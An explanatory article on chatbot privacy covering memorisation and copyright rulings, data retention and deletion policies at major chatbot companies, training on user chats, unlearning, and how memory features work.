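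The High Court in London ruled mostly against Getty Images, a picture agency that had sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. The judge found that the model did not store copies of Getty's photographs and so was not itself an infringing copy. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took the copyright question to the Court of Appeal in 2026.

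The Munich court went further in July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, a company whose AI generates music. In Tageblatt's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* (2026), a German newspaper's report, a central question is whether the AI stores the songs. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court reasoned that if people can get the original out of the model, the model has copied it. The court compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 file, which discards some detail but is still a copy.

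That comparison works for songs that a model reproduces, but it is misleading for the model as a whole. A JPEG keeps the entire picture at slightly lower quality, whereas a language model may keep one book almost perfectly and nothing recognisable of the next. The Munich and London rulings also conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of model under different laws, and the lyrics in the first GEMA case came out in response to simple prompts. Memorisation varies so much that a court could be right about one model and wrong about another.

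A chatbot company can also be liable for what its product writes, regardless of what the model's weights contain. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested Google could be liable for Gemini answers that infringe copyright. This matters for products that search the web, because they can copy an article that was never in the training data.

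Data protection authorities also disagree about whether language models store personal data. In a discussion paper of July 2024, the Hamburg authority argued that they don't, because their weights contain only fragments of words and the mathematical relationships between them. On this view, people's rights to access their data and have it corrected or deleted apply to a chatbot product's inputs and outputs, but not to the model itself.

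In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, took a different position in Opinion 28/2024. It said regulators can't assume a model is anonymous if its training data included personal data. They have to assess, for each model, how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from it, deliberately or by accident. A model counts as anonymous only if that likelihood is insignificant. If a model isn't anonymous, a person might be able to demand unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model.

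The Board's approach fits the measurements better. Hamburg is right that the weights contain no readable records, but a model can still reproduce a text from them. Llama 3.1 70B and Pythia 12B were both trained on the same Harry Potter book, and only a test could have shown that Llama had kept nearly all of it and Pythia almost none.

### Famous texts and single uploads

The evidence of heavy memorisation comes mainly from text that exists in many copies. A large model is likely to be able to reproduce long passages of a famous novel, a well-known speech or a standard software licence. A model can also reproduce text without having been trained on the original. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, which its developer had not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The model could reproduce only four short stretches, all of them famous quotations,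 including lines from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

An unpublished paper or a medical letter that someone uploads can enter a model's weights only if the company uses it for training, and even then it might be a single copy among trillions of tokens. Models rarely reproduce such text. When Morris and colleagues trained models on enough data with all duplicates removed, the models completed passages from the training data hardly more often than other passages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a test in which a European model's developers gave it the first half of each of 965 training documents. On average, its continuations differed clearly from the originals. One of the closer matches was a long Estonian medical text that had been in the training data several times.

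But a single copy still carries some risk. Eichin and colleagues found that models memorise some rare passages as well as repeated ones. The stage of training also matters. Developers often use conversations for fine-tuning, the later rounds of training that shape how a chatbot responds, which use much less data than the first round. If the results of Wei and colleagues carry over to fine-tuning, text that arrives late and in a smaller collection should leave a stronger trace. Experiments in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) showed that fine-tuned models can reproduce some contributed text almost word for word, and that a malicious contributor can make this happen more often.

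A private document can also end up in many copies. Someone who pastes the same CV into fifty chats creates fifty near-duplicates, and a paper that was unpublished when uploaded may later appear on a dozen websites. Companies can look for such repeats before training, but users can't see whether they have.

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how often a commercial chatbot reproduces something one user typed once. Outside researchers would need the company's training data to measure this, and few companies release it. The experiments suggest the risk is low for a long document and harder to judge for a short, distinctive detail, such as an ID number next to a name.

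## What happens to an uploaded file or message

A company can keep an uploaded document on its servers for years, even if no model memorises it. Whether users expect this depends on where they think their data goes, and when people draw the path their data takes, they often leave out the company.

### Where people think their data goes

Wang and colleagues identified four mental models in drawings by the 21 participants in their hotel-booking study, all in the United States. Each model is named after the chatbot's role in it.

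| Mental model | Where the data goes | People, for Gemini | People, for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key player | To the chatbot, which handles the booking with data from its parent company | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | Through the chatbot to the parent company, which does the booking | 4 | 0 |
| Representation | To the chatbot and its parent company, which are the same thing | 4 | 0 |
| Agent | To the chatbot, which passes it straight to the hotel service | 9 | 21 |

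These ideas affected whom people trusted. P2, who saw Gemini as a key player, thought Google had stricter rules than Gemini and guessed that Google kept his details in a separate, safer database. P9 was fairly relaxed about giving Gemini her card details because "Gemini is Google". P5 also equated the two, and refused to share card details for that reason.

With ChatGPT, all 21 participants held the agent model, so none of them pictured OpenAI as part of the data flow. Twenty had privacy concerns about Gemini, but only five had any about ChatGPT. The researchers put this down partly to the Expedia logo, which made it obvious where ChatGPT was sending the search. Most participants didn't notice the Google Hotels icon in Gemini, or took it for another part of Google.

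The unanimous result for ChatGPT may be partly due to its name. Someone who thinks of ChatGPT as a company would draw one box labelled "ChatGPT", which looks the same as leaving the company out. The two tasks also differed, since ChatGPT ended by giving a link to Expedia, whereas Gemini appeared to make the booking itself. The study is therefore weak evidence that people generally worry less when a chatbot relies on another company's service.

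Wang and colleagues consider all four models incomplete or inaccurate. The representation model comes closest, though, on who ends up with the data. ChatGPT and Gemini are products, and whatever people type into them goes to OpenAI or Google. The hotel service gets its own copy and follows its own rules. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* warns that an outside service connected to a custom version of ChatGPT may keep data for longer than 30 days and use it for other purposes. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that deleting a Gemini chat doesn't delete anything Gemini has already shared with a connected app.

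### From the upload to the reply

Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) and found that 35% discussed their personal finances with the chatbot. Suppose one of them uploads last year's tax return, a long PDF with all its schedules and receipts, and asks whether she can deduct her home office.

When someone uploads a file, such as a tax return, their browser or app encrypts it and sends it to the company's servers. The servers decrypt it because the software there has to read it. This encryption protects the file from someone snooping on a café's wifi, but not from the company.

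OpenAI stores files uploaded through its Mac app in the cloud, even though the app is installed on the user's own computer, and ties them to the user's account, as *How is data retained in the macOS app?* explains. OpenAI treats a screenshot taken within a chat like any other upload.

An uploaded file stays on the user's computer only if the model runs there too. Christakis (2026) notes in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that a growing number of technically skilled people run open-weight models such as Llama on their own hardware, so no provider can keep or review their chats. These models are usually smaller and less capable, however, and most people lack the equipment and skill to run them. The same brand name can cover both arrangements. Using DeepSeek's chatbot sends messages to DeepSeek, but running a downloaded DeepSeek model offline does not.

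Once the file has arrived, software extracts the text. A PDF made on a computer usually contains the text already, but a scan or a photo is only a picture. Gemini uses Google Lens, Google's image-recognition technology, to read text in pictures that people add to their messages. If the software misreads a 3 as an 8, the model may work from the wrong figure, and the reply will not show that this happened.

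Unless the document is short, the product typically splits it into passages of perhaps a few hundred words and retrieves only those that seem relevant to the question. To do this, a separate model called an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, known as an embedding. Developers train it so that passages with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions, if one pictures each list as an arrow. The embedding model converts the question in the same way. The software then compares the question, *q*, with each passage, *p*:

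cosine similarity = (q · p) ÷ (length of q × length of p)

To get q · p, the software multiplies each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other, then adds up the results. The length of each arrow is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in its list. The similarity is 1 if the two arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

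Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. With only two, and with invented values, the home-office question might become (3, 1), and the comparison would look like this:

| Passage in the tax return | Embedding | q · p | Product of the lengths | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home office expenses | (4, 2) | 12 + 2 = 14 | √10 × √20 ≈ 14.14 | 0.99 |
| Employer's details | (1, 5) | 3 + 5 = 8 | √10 × √26 ≈ 16.12 | 0.50 |
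| Gifts to charity | (−1, 4) | −3 + 4 = 1 | √10 × √17 ≈ 13.04 | 0.08 |

Dividing by the lengths means only the direction counts, so a passage at (8, 4) would score the same as the one at (4, 2). The chatbot software adds the highest-scoring passages to the context along with the question, and the model writes its reply from that text.

This method causes some mistakes that would puzzle anyone who assumes the chatbot has read the whole file. If the user asks whether anything is missing from her tax return, the software looks for passages that resemble her question, but a missing signature has no text to match. Some products also search by keyword or let the model search the file several times, which helps but doesn't guarantee that the model receives every page.

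OpenAI says that the retrieved passages remain accessible for the life of the conversation, only to that user and only in that thread.

### Who can read it

The chat history on the user's screen is only part of what the company stores. By the time the reply appears, the company has the original file and the conversation, including any figures that the reply repeats. It may also have the extracted text and the embeddings. Google's notice lists much more data that it collects with a Gemini chat, including the model's thinking steps, device identifiers, crash reports and the user's general location. Before Google stores a location with the chat, it blurs it to an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users.

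Companies also run automated safety checks on conversations. Christakis describes how Anthropic, the company behind Claude, uses specially trained versions of Claude to monitor chats in real time. It also condenses chats into summaries of a whole account, which can reveal patterns such as an automated influence campaign. Staff may then read conversations that the checks flag. The checks are unlikely to flag a tax return, but people can also read ordinary chats, because companies use human review to judge and improve replies.

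Christakis, a law professor at Université Grenoble Alpes, compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek from the position of an ordinary adult customer. Between 1 and 23 February 2026 he collected their privacy policies, help pages, settings screens and on-screen warnings. He left out business accounts, which usually have different terms, and didn't examine voice modes systematically. Where the wording was unclear, he recorded that as a finding instead of guessing what the company meant. He did not inspect the companies' systems, so his study is good evidence of what the companies promise and what they reserve the right to do, but not of how often anyone at OpenAI reads a chat.

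All five companies reserve the right to have people read conversations. They say this affects "some chats" or involves a limited number of authorised staff, and users usually can't find out whether a reviewer has seen a particular chat. Google is the most direct. Its notice begins "Please don't enter confidential information that you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". Christakis praises the warning's candour but doesn't think it is enough. He cites a task force of European data protection authorities, which concluded that a company can't transfer its legal responsibility to users by telling them to be careful about what they type.

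Google and Anthropic detach chats from the user's account before reviewers see them, and Christakis reports that both also use automated filters to remove personal details. These steps should work well for a question about the French Revolution. A tax return is riskier because it contains its owner's name, address, employer and income, and any details the filters miss could still identify her.

### How long it stays there

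Companies treat saved chats, deleted chats and temporary chats differently. ChatGPT keeps saved chats until the user deletes them, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Gemini deletes them automatically after 18 months, unless the user changes this to 3 months, 36 months or never. Claude users decide when to delete their chats, but Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that if they let the company train on their chats, it may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years.

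The table shows what happens in the other cases. Most details for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude come from company pages current in the second half of 2026, including Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*. The entries for Grok, DeepSeek and ChatGPT's reviewed chats are Christakis's findings from February.

| Chatbot | Chats the user deletes | Chats that people review | Temporary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
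| ChatGPT | Removed within 30 days, with exceptions | No separate period disclosed | A copy for up to 30 days |
| Gemini | Removed, except for reviewed copies | Up to 3 years, even if the user deletes them | 72 hours |
| Claude | Removed within 30 days, with exceptions | Up to 2 years if flagged as a violation | 30 days |
| Grok | Removed within 30 days | No separate period disclosed | About 30 days, with exceptions |
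| DeepSeek | Unclear | No clear period | None listed |

The user with the tax return could easily leave a copy behind. ChatGPT can save uploaded files in a Library or Space, and she has to delete those copies separately because deleting the chat doesn't remove them. OpenAI's help page lists deleting the chat as one way to delete an upload, but this works only if there is no separate copy.

Gemini users can't delete a copy of a file or message that a reviewer has already seen, because Google has disconnected it from their account. If a user submits feedback on a reply, Google also collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including any uploads. It can keep the reviewed feedback and related conversations for up to three years, even if the user has turned off Gemini's "Keep activity" setting and might expect Google to delete a chat after 72 hours.

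Anthropic's safety software assigns scores to a flagged chat, and the company may keep them for up to seven years. Christakis calculates that if the software flagged a conversation in 2026, Anthropic could have the text until 2028 and the scores until 2033. The scores are numbers and don't contain the conversation, but they show that it triggered a safety check.

Temporary chats stay out of the user's history, but the company still receives and processes them. The stated retention period is 72 hours for Gemini and about 30 days for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. However, Google's human reviewers can see temporary chats for safety reasons, and its general rule is to keep reviewed chats for up to three years. In ChatGPT, a temporary chat becomes an ordinary one if the user saves it.

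### When deletion doesn't work

Most of these deletion periods have an exception for legal obligations. In 2025 that exception applied to a large share of ChatGPT's users. The New York Times and other plaintiffs in a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI asked the court to make the company preserve users' conversations as possible evidence. The resulting order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, including chats that users had deleted, but exempted Enterprise and Edu accounts.

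A person who deleted a chat in June 2025 would have seen it disappear from their account as usual, while OpenAI kept a copy under legal hold. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says its obligations under the court order ended on 26 September 2025. In October the company was still storing a limited set of data from April to September, but no longer any conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. According to the company, only a small legal and security team could access the data. OpenAI was a party to the case and called the demand an overreach, so its page isn't a neutral guide to whether the order was justified, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate how many of its customers were affected.

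In December 2025, a federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to the opposing lawyers in a copyright case. Christakis (2026) adds in the second part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that within three months the demand had grown to more than 100 million de-identified conversations. Almost all belonged to people uninvolved in the lawsuit.

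Police and other authorities can also obtain chats with a subpoena, court order or warrant, as they can with other companies' records. If they first ask the company to preserve an account's data, deleting a chat or using a temporary one won't reliably get rid of it. Chats can also be exposed in ordinary lawsuits. The tax return and its owner's questions about it could come up in her divorce, because US law doesn't give conversations with a chatbot the protection it gives conversations with a lawyer.

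### Chats that became public

Chats can also become public without court involvement. According to Tran and colleagues, researchers discovered in August 2025 that Google's search engine was indexing ChatGPT conversations that users had inadvertently shared. Some contained passport numbers, medical records or employment histories.

A shared chat has its own web address, so the user can send it to a friend. Anyone with the link can open the page, and search engines that find it can list it in their results unless the site blocks this. Taking the page down later doesn't remove copies other people have made.

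When someone's medical history turned up in this way, the search engine had found a web page, and the model's weights were not involved. A person who came across their own history might well conclude that ChatGPT had learned it and was telling other people. Not creating the link would have kept the page out of the search results, but opting out of training would not.

Grok transcripts may also have been publicly indexed. When Christakis asked the five chatbots whether an academic's unpublished ideas could leak, Grok's reply mentioned about 370,000 such transcripts. He warns that chatbots are unreliable about their own companies' data practices, so this figure alone is weak evidence.

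Other chats have become public because a company failed to secure them. Tran and colleagues mention WotNot, a chatbot provider that exposed more than 340,000 private chat logs in December 2024 through an unprotected cloud system.

### Chats that the company can't read

A company can't hand over or lose a conversation that it never had in readable form. Meta launched a chat mode based on this idea, Incognito Chat, on 13 May 2026. Meta promises in *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) that the mode doesn't save conversations and processes messages in a secure environment that even Meta can't access. The servers still have to decrypt a message to answer it, but they do so inside hardware designed to keep the company out.

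Christakis calls Incognito Chat the first mass-market case of confidentiality that depends on a system's design instead of a company's promise. He had proposed something similar in March under the name "Sealed Mode", mainly for conversations about health. But Apple has a good claim to have done this earlier. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* likens Meta's system to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for the user's device. Apple says it can't access the content, which is used only to fulfil the request. This doesn't apply to requests the user chooses to send to ChatGPT.

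The main argument against such systems is that a company that can't see a conversation can't step in when somebody is in danger. Companies already decide, largely in private, which alarming chats to report to the police. Christakis illustrates the risk with three cases from 2025 and 2026, including a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Stronger privacy protects a person planning an attack as much as a person with a tax return or a medical question, and no technical design can fully avoid that trade-off.

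Users also have to trust Meta, or outside experts, that the hardware does what the company says. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* reports that the mechanism meant to let outsiders verify the system has faced scrutiny. Incognito Chat also appears to have handled only text at launch (Quartz, 2026), so anyone who wanted help with a tax return would have had to type in the figures.

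## Whether a chatbot learns from its conversations

People who say that a chatbot learns from its conversations can mean different things. Some think that the model changes while they type. Others think that the company later uses their chats to train a model that everyone shares, which is largely right, since most big chatbot companies do this with consumers' chats unless the user opts out. Still others think that they are gradually training a model of their own. In ordinary chatbots, the model does not change as people type and each user does not get a separate one, though a long conversation can make either belief seem obviously true.

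### What users think their messages do

In 2023 Zhang and colleagues asked 19 interviewees how ChatGPT improves. Eight thought the company uses messages to judge whether users are satisfied, and that the system gradually gives more answers like the ones people rated highly. P3 imagined human reviewers who label old answers as good or bad and decide which to reuse. Others pictured a kind of index, in which the system uses a question to find well-rated answers to similar questions. P1 couldn't see how a zip code in her message could affect an answer to somebody else.

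This fairly describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, the later rounds of training that use people's ratings. But the rated answer comes with the message that prompted it, and a later model may memorise details from that message too, so P1 had less reason to feel safe about her zip code than she thought.

Ten people thought that their messages become training data and can influence later answers. P11 thought ChatGPT might use his data "as an output for somebody else". Five of the ten had technical backgrounds. The other five didn't know how the training works but expected the system to reuse what they had typed.

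Eight of these ten had a shared model in mind, while the other two, P2 and P5, believed in a personal one. P2 was reluctant to share her account because she thought other people's messages would spoil the model's training. Sharing an account can't spoil the model, though it does let the other person read the chat history.

### Why chatting isn't training

In *Training is not the same as chatting*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) suspected that one of the most common misconceptions about language models was that they learn from conversations as they happen. He had heard from people who had wasted weeks pasting information into ChatGPT to "train" a better bot. He also knew of people who refused to try chatbots because they didn't want to contribute to the training data. Their concern had some basis, since companies may train on chats later.

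Willison thinks the mistake comes naturally from comparing chatbots with people. People learn from a conversation as it happens, and computers have better memories than people, so it seems reasonable to expect ChatGPT to remember everything.

Training changes each weight by a rule that fits on one line:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's error would grow if that weight increased slightly. To measure the error, the training software checks what probability the model gives to each actual next word in a text. In the earlier example about Australia, the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.66. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which is about 0.42 here and would be 0 if the probability were 1. The rule moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error, and the learning rate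 is a small number that keeps each step short.

During a conversation, the software that produces a chatbot's replies only calculates probabilities and picks words. It doesn't measure errors, compute gradients or change the model's weights. A user's correction only becomes part of the context, so the model may well repeat the mistake in a new chat if it has no memory feature.

Willison quotes an Anthropic engineer who explained that the company loads the same model file onto tens of thousands of servers and that the file never changes once loaded. One practical reason is that if each copy learned from its own users, the copies would soon differ, and the company would no longer be running the version it had tested.

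Storing a separate model for each user would also take up a lot of space. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so copies for 100 million users would fill 14 billion gigabytes. Developers can avoid most of this by training a small set of extra weights for each customer, and some businesses pay for models adapted this way. Ordinary chatbots usually personalise their answers by adding saved notes about the user to the context, which uses fewer resources.

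Running a model at home doesn't make it learn from its conversations. Willison warns that people who want a model on their own computer because they expect it to get to know them are likely to be disappointed.

### How a chat becomes training data

Companies train their models in periodic runs, as Christakis notes, so a model can't learn an idea from one user and immediately repeat it to the next. The companies keep most details of the training secret, but they describe its outline in their documents.

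The company starts with the conversations it has stored, leaves out those it has promised not to use, such as temporary chats and the chats of people who have opted out, and filters the rest. Google says it detaches and filters this data, as it does before human review. Microsoft says it removes names, phone numbers and addresses, and blurs faces in images.

The model may be trained directly to predict some of the remaining text. Other chats go to reviewers, who look for poor answers and suggest better ones. If a chatbot had told the woman with the tax return that she could deduct her whole rent, a reviewer might write a corrected answer, and training on it would make the model more likely to answer similar questions that way. This would mainly affect how the model handles home-office questions in general. But if the filters had missed her employer's name, it would also be in the training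 text.

Developers train a copy of the model, test it and release it as a new version. Until then, everyone keeps using the old weights.

Willison doubts that companies put everything people type into the next training run, because they don't want low-quality text or private details in their models. He adds that the companies are too secretive for outsiders to be sure. What share of chats any company uses, and how it chooses them, is still mostly unknown.

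The update rule does not require months between runs, so a company could collect ratings during the day and update its model overnight. Chats would then train the shared model within a day, but the model would still stay the same during a conversation. Frequent updates would also change a chatbot's general behaviour much more than its knowledge of any one person, because thousands of users may reward shorter answers, while a particular fact about somebody's life usually comes from one account.

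Researchers use the term "continual learning" for systems that keep learning after release. A chatbot that updated its weights after every message would fit the most literal version of the folk belief that chatbots learn from their conversations. It would also be hard to run safely, because new training can overwrite what a model learned earlier, malicious users could teach it falsehoods, and the developer couldn't test each version before people used it.

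### Which companies train on chats by default

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) analysed 28 policies and related documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates, these companies have nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The paper concluded that all six train on consumers' chats by default.

The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies didn't mention AI training, so King and colleagues relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot about using people's interactions to improve its AI models. Companies tend to write that they "may" train on chats, and the researchers assume that a company does unless it rules this out. That assumption is sensible for someone deciding what to type, but it doesn't show how many chats each company uses.

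Microsoft's policy excludes the contents of uploaded files from training, while Google's allows training on them. Microsoft also doesn't train on the chats of logged-in users under 18, and Google trains on teenagers' chats only if they opt in. King and colleagues found no clear way to opt out of training by Meta.

Business customers' chats usually aren't used for training unless the customers agree to it. Paying for a consumer subscription doesn't change the default to no training. P17 was surprised to learn in 2023 that OpenAI could train on his chats, because he paid for ChatGPT Plus. Christakis found in February 2026 that training was still on by default for every consumer plan, from Free to Pro.

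Anthropic was the exception until September 2025. It didn't train on consumers' chats unless they opted in or submitted feedback, which Christakis calls a significant selling point. The company then reversed the default. Existing users had until 28 September to accept the new terms, and anyone who accepted without switching off a setting called "Help Improve Claude" agreed to training. Reopening an older chat brings it under the new setting too. Someone who learned in the spring of 2025 that Claude didn't train on chats by default was therefore right at the time but wrong by the autumn.

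The table summarises what Christakis found at the five services he studied, as of 23 February 2026.

| Chatbot | Training on by default? | Cost of opting out | Exception for feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | None stated | Rating a reply can release the whole conversation |
| Gemini | Yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | The user loses the saved chat history | The opt-out applies only if the user submits no feedback |
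| Claude | Yes, since September 2025 | None stated | None reported |
| Grok | Yes | None stated | Rating a reply can release the whole conversation |
| DeepSeek | Unclear, but the policy allows training | Unclear | None reported |

The feedback exception is easy to trigger by accident. If a ChatGPT or Grok user who has opted out clicks thumbs-down on one bad answer, the company may train on the entire conversation. For Grok on X, the warning appears on a help page, not on the screen where people opt out. The eight interviewees who thought that companies learn only from ratings, and not from the messages themselves, would have had no reason to expect a rating to let the company train on the conversation.

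In 2023, ChatGPT users who opted out of training lost their chat history, which P17 wasn't willing to give up. OpenAI has since separated the two settings, but Google still ties them together for Gemini, so someone who returns to the same chat for weeks to work on a project has a strong reason to leave training on.

An opt-out doesn't cover everything a company might call improvement. Anthropic may still use chats flagged by its safety software to train the models that detect harmful content. X's terms of service, revised in January 2026, let the company use people's prompts and Grok's replies "for any purpose", including training. According to Christakis, these terms appear to undercut the opt-out in X's settings.

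### Uploads to Google Search

In 2026 Google introduced new settings for Search and related services such as Maps and Translate. Android Authority's *Google is giving you more control over search history and personalization* (2026) described them in May as a way to manage saved history and personal recommendations separately. By July the coverage was more critical, and Engadget's *Google now uses your uploaded search media to train AI* (2026) reported that Google could now train AI on images, files, audio and video that people upload through its search tools, including photos in Google Lens and voice searches.

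According to Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations*, the new settings follow each person's earlier choices. If someone had already turned off Web & App Activity, the older setting for search history, the new one is off too, so Engadget's report that every user was automatically opted in isn't quite right. For everyone who had left it on, a choice made years ago about saving searches may now also cover their photos and recordings. Users can keep their history but exclude these uploads by unticking "Save media".

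According to Google's *Find & manage Search Services History*, Google keeps data used for training for up to four years. It asks permission before showing uploaded media to outside reviewers to improve its models. Turning the setting off stops Google from training on future activity, unless the user provides feedback. Google can still use past history that the user hasn't deleted.

Gemini's "Keep Activity" setting does not cover AI Mode, the chatbot-like part of Google Search. Google may therefore save a person's AI Mode conversations and use them for training even if that person has turned the setting off in Gemini. Users would need a fairly detailed idea of Google's products to expect this.

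### What people expect from opting out and deleting

In *Hoovered up as a data point* (2025), Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues surveyed 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least monthly. They recruited participants through a paid research platform and didn't mention privacy in the invitation. They showed participants screens from an invented, unbranded chatbot modelled on ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and asked what its privacy controls would do.

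On the opt-out question, 54% correctly answered that the company would stop using their data for future training but that the model would keep patterns it had already learned. Another 36% thought opting out would also remove those patterns, and the remaining 10% thought it would have no effect.

The survey also asked when various things would happen after a user deleted all their chats or their whole account:

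| When the model would lose patterns learned from the user's data | After deleting all chats | After deleting the account |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately or within days | 43% | 46% |
| Within weeks, months or years | 9% | 8% |
| Never | 47% | 46% |

People in general may do worse on these questions than the participants, more than 70% of whom had been to university. Some people in a pilot study didn't know what model training was, so the researchers added a short definition at the start of the survey.

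The answers also seem to depend on how the question is asked. When the same survey described a chatbot whose model keeps information after the original has been deleted, 98% of participants said this was possible. At least 41% must therefore have thought it possible and still expected the model to lose within days what it had learned from their own chats. Perhaps they saw it as something that could go wrong, but took the delete button as assurance that it wouldn't.

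Most participants (76%) had heard that companies might train on chats, but only 61 people (29%) knew that they could opt out, and 15 (7%) had done so. Malki and colleagues suspect that many people understand "training" only vaguely, as using data to improve an app. One participant complained that "you're not sure what you're even being asked permission for".

Deleting the chat history was the most common precaution, taken by 31%. Deleting a chat can keep it out of a future training run if the company hasn't yet copied it into a training set. But deletion doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on that chat.

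### Why it is hard to make a model forget

Unlearning would do what many people already expect the delete button to do, but the way a model updates its weights makes it difficult. For example, a model might have a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each number in its training data. Anna's number is 4, so the weight moves to 2. Ben's number is 10, so the weight then moves to 6.

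Now Anna asks the company to remove her number. Her step added 2, and subtracting it leaves 4. But a model that had never trained on Anna's number would have moved halfway from 0 to 10, which is 5. Subtraction gives the wrong answer because Ben's step depended on where Anna's had left the weight. With only two numbers, the company can start again and train on Ben's alone. A large language model has billions of weights, and training one can take months and cost millions of dollars in electricity, so no company can start again for every request.

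Unlearning techniques try to approximate a model that never saw the unwanted text, without retraining from scratch. One approach is to run the update rule in reverse on that text, so that the model becomes worse at predicting it, while training on other text to preserve the model's other abilities. This works best when the developer knows exactly what to remove. Chats are harder to handle because a person's illness, street and employer may be spread over a dozen messages, none of which looks sensitive by itself. It is also hard to prove that the information is gone, since a differently worded question might still bring it out.

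Malki and colleagues reported in 2025 that these techniques performed questionably on models with very large training sets, and that companies hadn't adopted them widely. That creates a legal problem in Europe, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. A company can delete the stored chat, leave it out of the next training run and block some outputs that would reveal it. But traces of the chat may remain in the current model until the company withdraws that model, and in any successor built from the same weights.

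US regulators have sometimes gone much further. King and colleagues cite three cases in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies delete both the personal information they had used to train AI systems and the resulting algorithms. None of the companies developed large language models. Deleting a chatbot's model would remove what it had learned from one person's chats, but it would also take the chatbot away from all its other users.

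## Memory features and the profile of a user

A chatbot with a memory feature can bring up a user's job or diet months after she mentioned it. People who notice this have to guess how it works, and their guesses affect what they are willing to type.

### How users explain the memory

*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* is based on interviews with 18 Chinese chatbot users aged 19 to 27, most of them students. The interviews were mainly about ChatGPT's memory feature, and the researchers identified four mental models.

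Some participants thought of memory as a buffer that lasts for one conversation, so they opened a new chat when ChatGPT got stuck. The researchers warn that people who think this way may type sensitive information because they expect it to disappear, but don't describe anyone who did.

Others thought that memory adds their chats to the training data. One participant wondered whether the company relabels old chats and feeds them back into the model, and worried that this had been happening "from the very beginning". People who believe this fear that private information will become a permanent part of the model and reach other users. They are wrong about how memory works, but the fear has some basis. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may also use remembered information when it trains on the chats of people who haven't opted out.

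A third group, often people with some technical knowledge, thought that ChatGPT actively summarises what they tell it. A participant in software engineering imagined that it extracts the points it needs and stores them in a separate "memory". This is the most accurate of the four models, but it didn't reassure the people who held it. The same participant doubted that deleting a memory would remove it from the company's database. Another feared that details such as a school and a student number could be combined into a "comprehensive profile", and didn't want ChatGPT to have a memory at all.

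The remaining participants said they didn't know how memory works. One was unsure whether ChatGPT had a memory feature, but compared having it make inferences about them to "running naked". Even an AI researcher in the study had never used the feature.

Whatever they believed, many participants held back information such as bank card numbers and unpublished papers. Some also wanted ChatGPT to remember more, so that they wouldn't have to explain the same assignment again.

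### How a memory feature works

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory in April 2024 as a list of notes called "saved memories". ChatGPT wrote them during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". In April 2025 the company added a background process that draws on the user's past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a 2026 redesign that bases the whole memory system on this process. The process combines many conversations into a summary and keeps updating it, without the user having to ask for anything to be included.

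Suppose that a man asks ChatGPT for a lentil recipe in March and mentions that he became a vegetarian in January. In June he asks where he could eat near his office. The memory feature connects the two conversations in four steps:

1. **Extraction.** A model processes the March conversation and writes a short note, such as "The user has been a vegetarian since January".
2. **Storage.** The software saves the note with his account, outside the model.
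3. **Selection.** When he asks about restaurants, the software looks for relevant notes. It can do this by similarity of meaning, as with passages from an uploaded file. His diet is relevant here, but his tax return isn't.
4. **Insertion.** The software places the note in the context along with his question. The model can then search the web for vegetarian restaurants near his office and write a reply from the results.

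Without the note in its context, the model could just as easily have suggested a steakhouse.

Each step can go wrong. If he had wanted the recipe for a vegetarian sister, the extraction step could wrongly record that he was vegetarian, and he would get the wrong restaurants until he noticed. Notes also go out of date. OpenAI gives the example of a traveller who still gets dinner suggestions for Singapore after flying home. The redesigned system should prevent this by changing "going to Singapore" to "went to Singapore". A participant in the interview study had seen a mistake in selection, when old questions about combustion affected answers about an unrelated course.

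In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined what ChatGPT had saved before the redesign. They recruited 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who requested their data from OpenAI under European data protection law and donated it. ChatGPT had saved a total of 2,050 memories for 65 of them. In the conversations that produced these memories, about one message in eleven led to a memory.

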